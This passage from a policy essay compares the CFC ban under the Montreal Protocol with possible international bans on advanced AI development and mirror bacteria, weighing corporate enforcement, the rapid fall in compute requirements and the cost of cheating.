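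Private companies do most of the work in both fields, which partly helps a ban hold. A government can refuse to be inspected or leave a treaty, but a company has to obey the law where it operates, and even countries that lag in technology have fined Google billions of dollars. Emery-Xu and colleagues doubt that this advantage will last for AI, because governments that recognise its military value may take over more of its development. DuPont had something else to sell when CFCs became illegal, but an AI company that had to stop building more capable models would lose its main way of competing. In biology, many governments have yet to write any rules for companies to obey. The biosecurity organisation IBBIS found that 94% of countries had no national oversight of dual-use research.

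Finally, AI moves much faster than the ozone negotiations did. Scientists warned about CFCs in 1974, governments agreed on the protocol 13 years later, and rich countries needed another eight years to stop using most of the chemicals. The superintelligence draft cites a threefold annual fall in the computation needed for a given AI capability. If that rate held for eight years, the computation needed would fall by a factor of more than 6,500, so any limit based on computation would have to change many times during a phase-out that long.

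Violating the CFC ban also did limited damage to the ozone layer. The illegal CFC-11 emissions were not announced until about five years after the first signs of them, but NOAA estimates that they will add less than 2.5% to the atmosphere's total chlorine from such long-lived gases. An AI system that gave one country decisive power might leave the others unable to retaliate, so the threat of renewed competition would no longer deter cheating. The escape of a mirror bacterium might be just as irreversible, but mirror bacteria are probably at least a decade away, which is slightly longer than rich countries took to end most CFC use after the protocol was signed.
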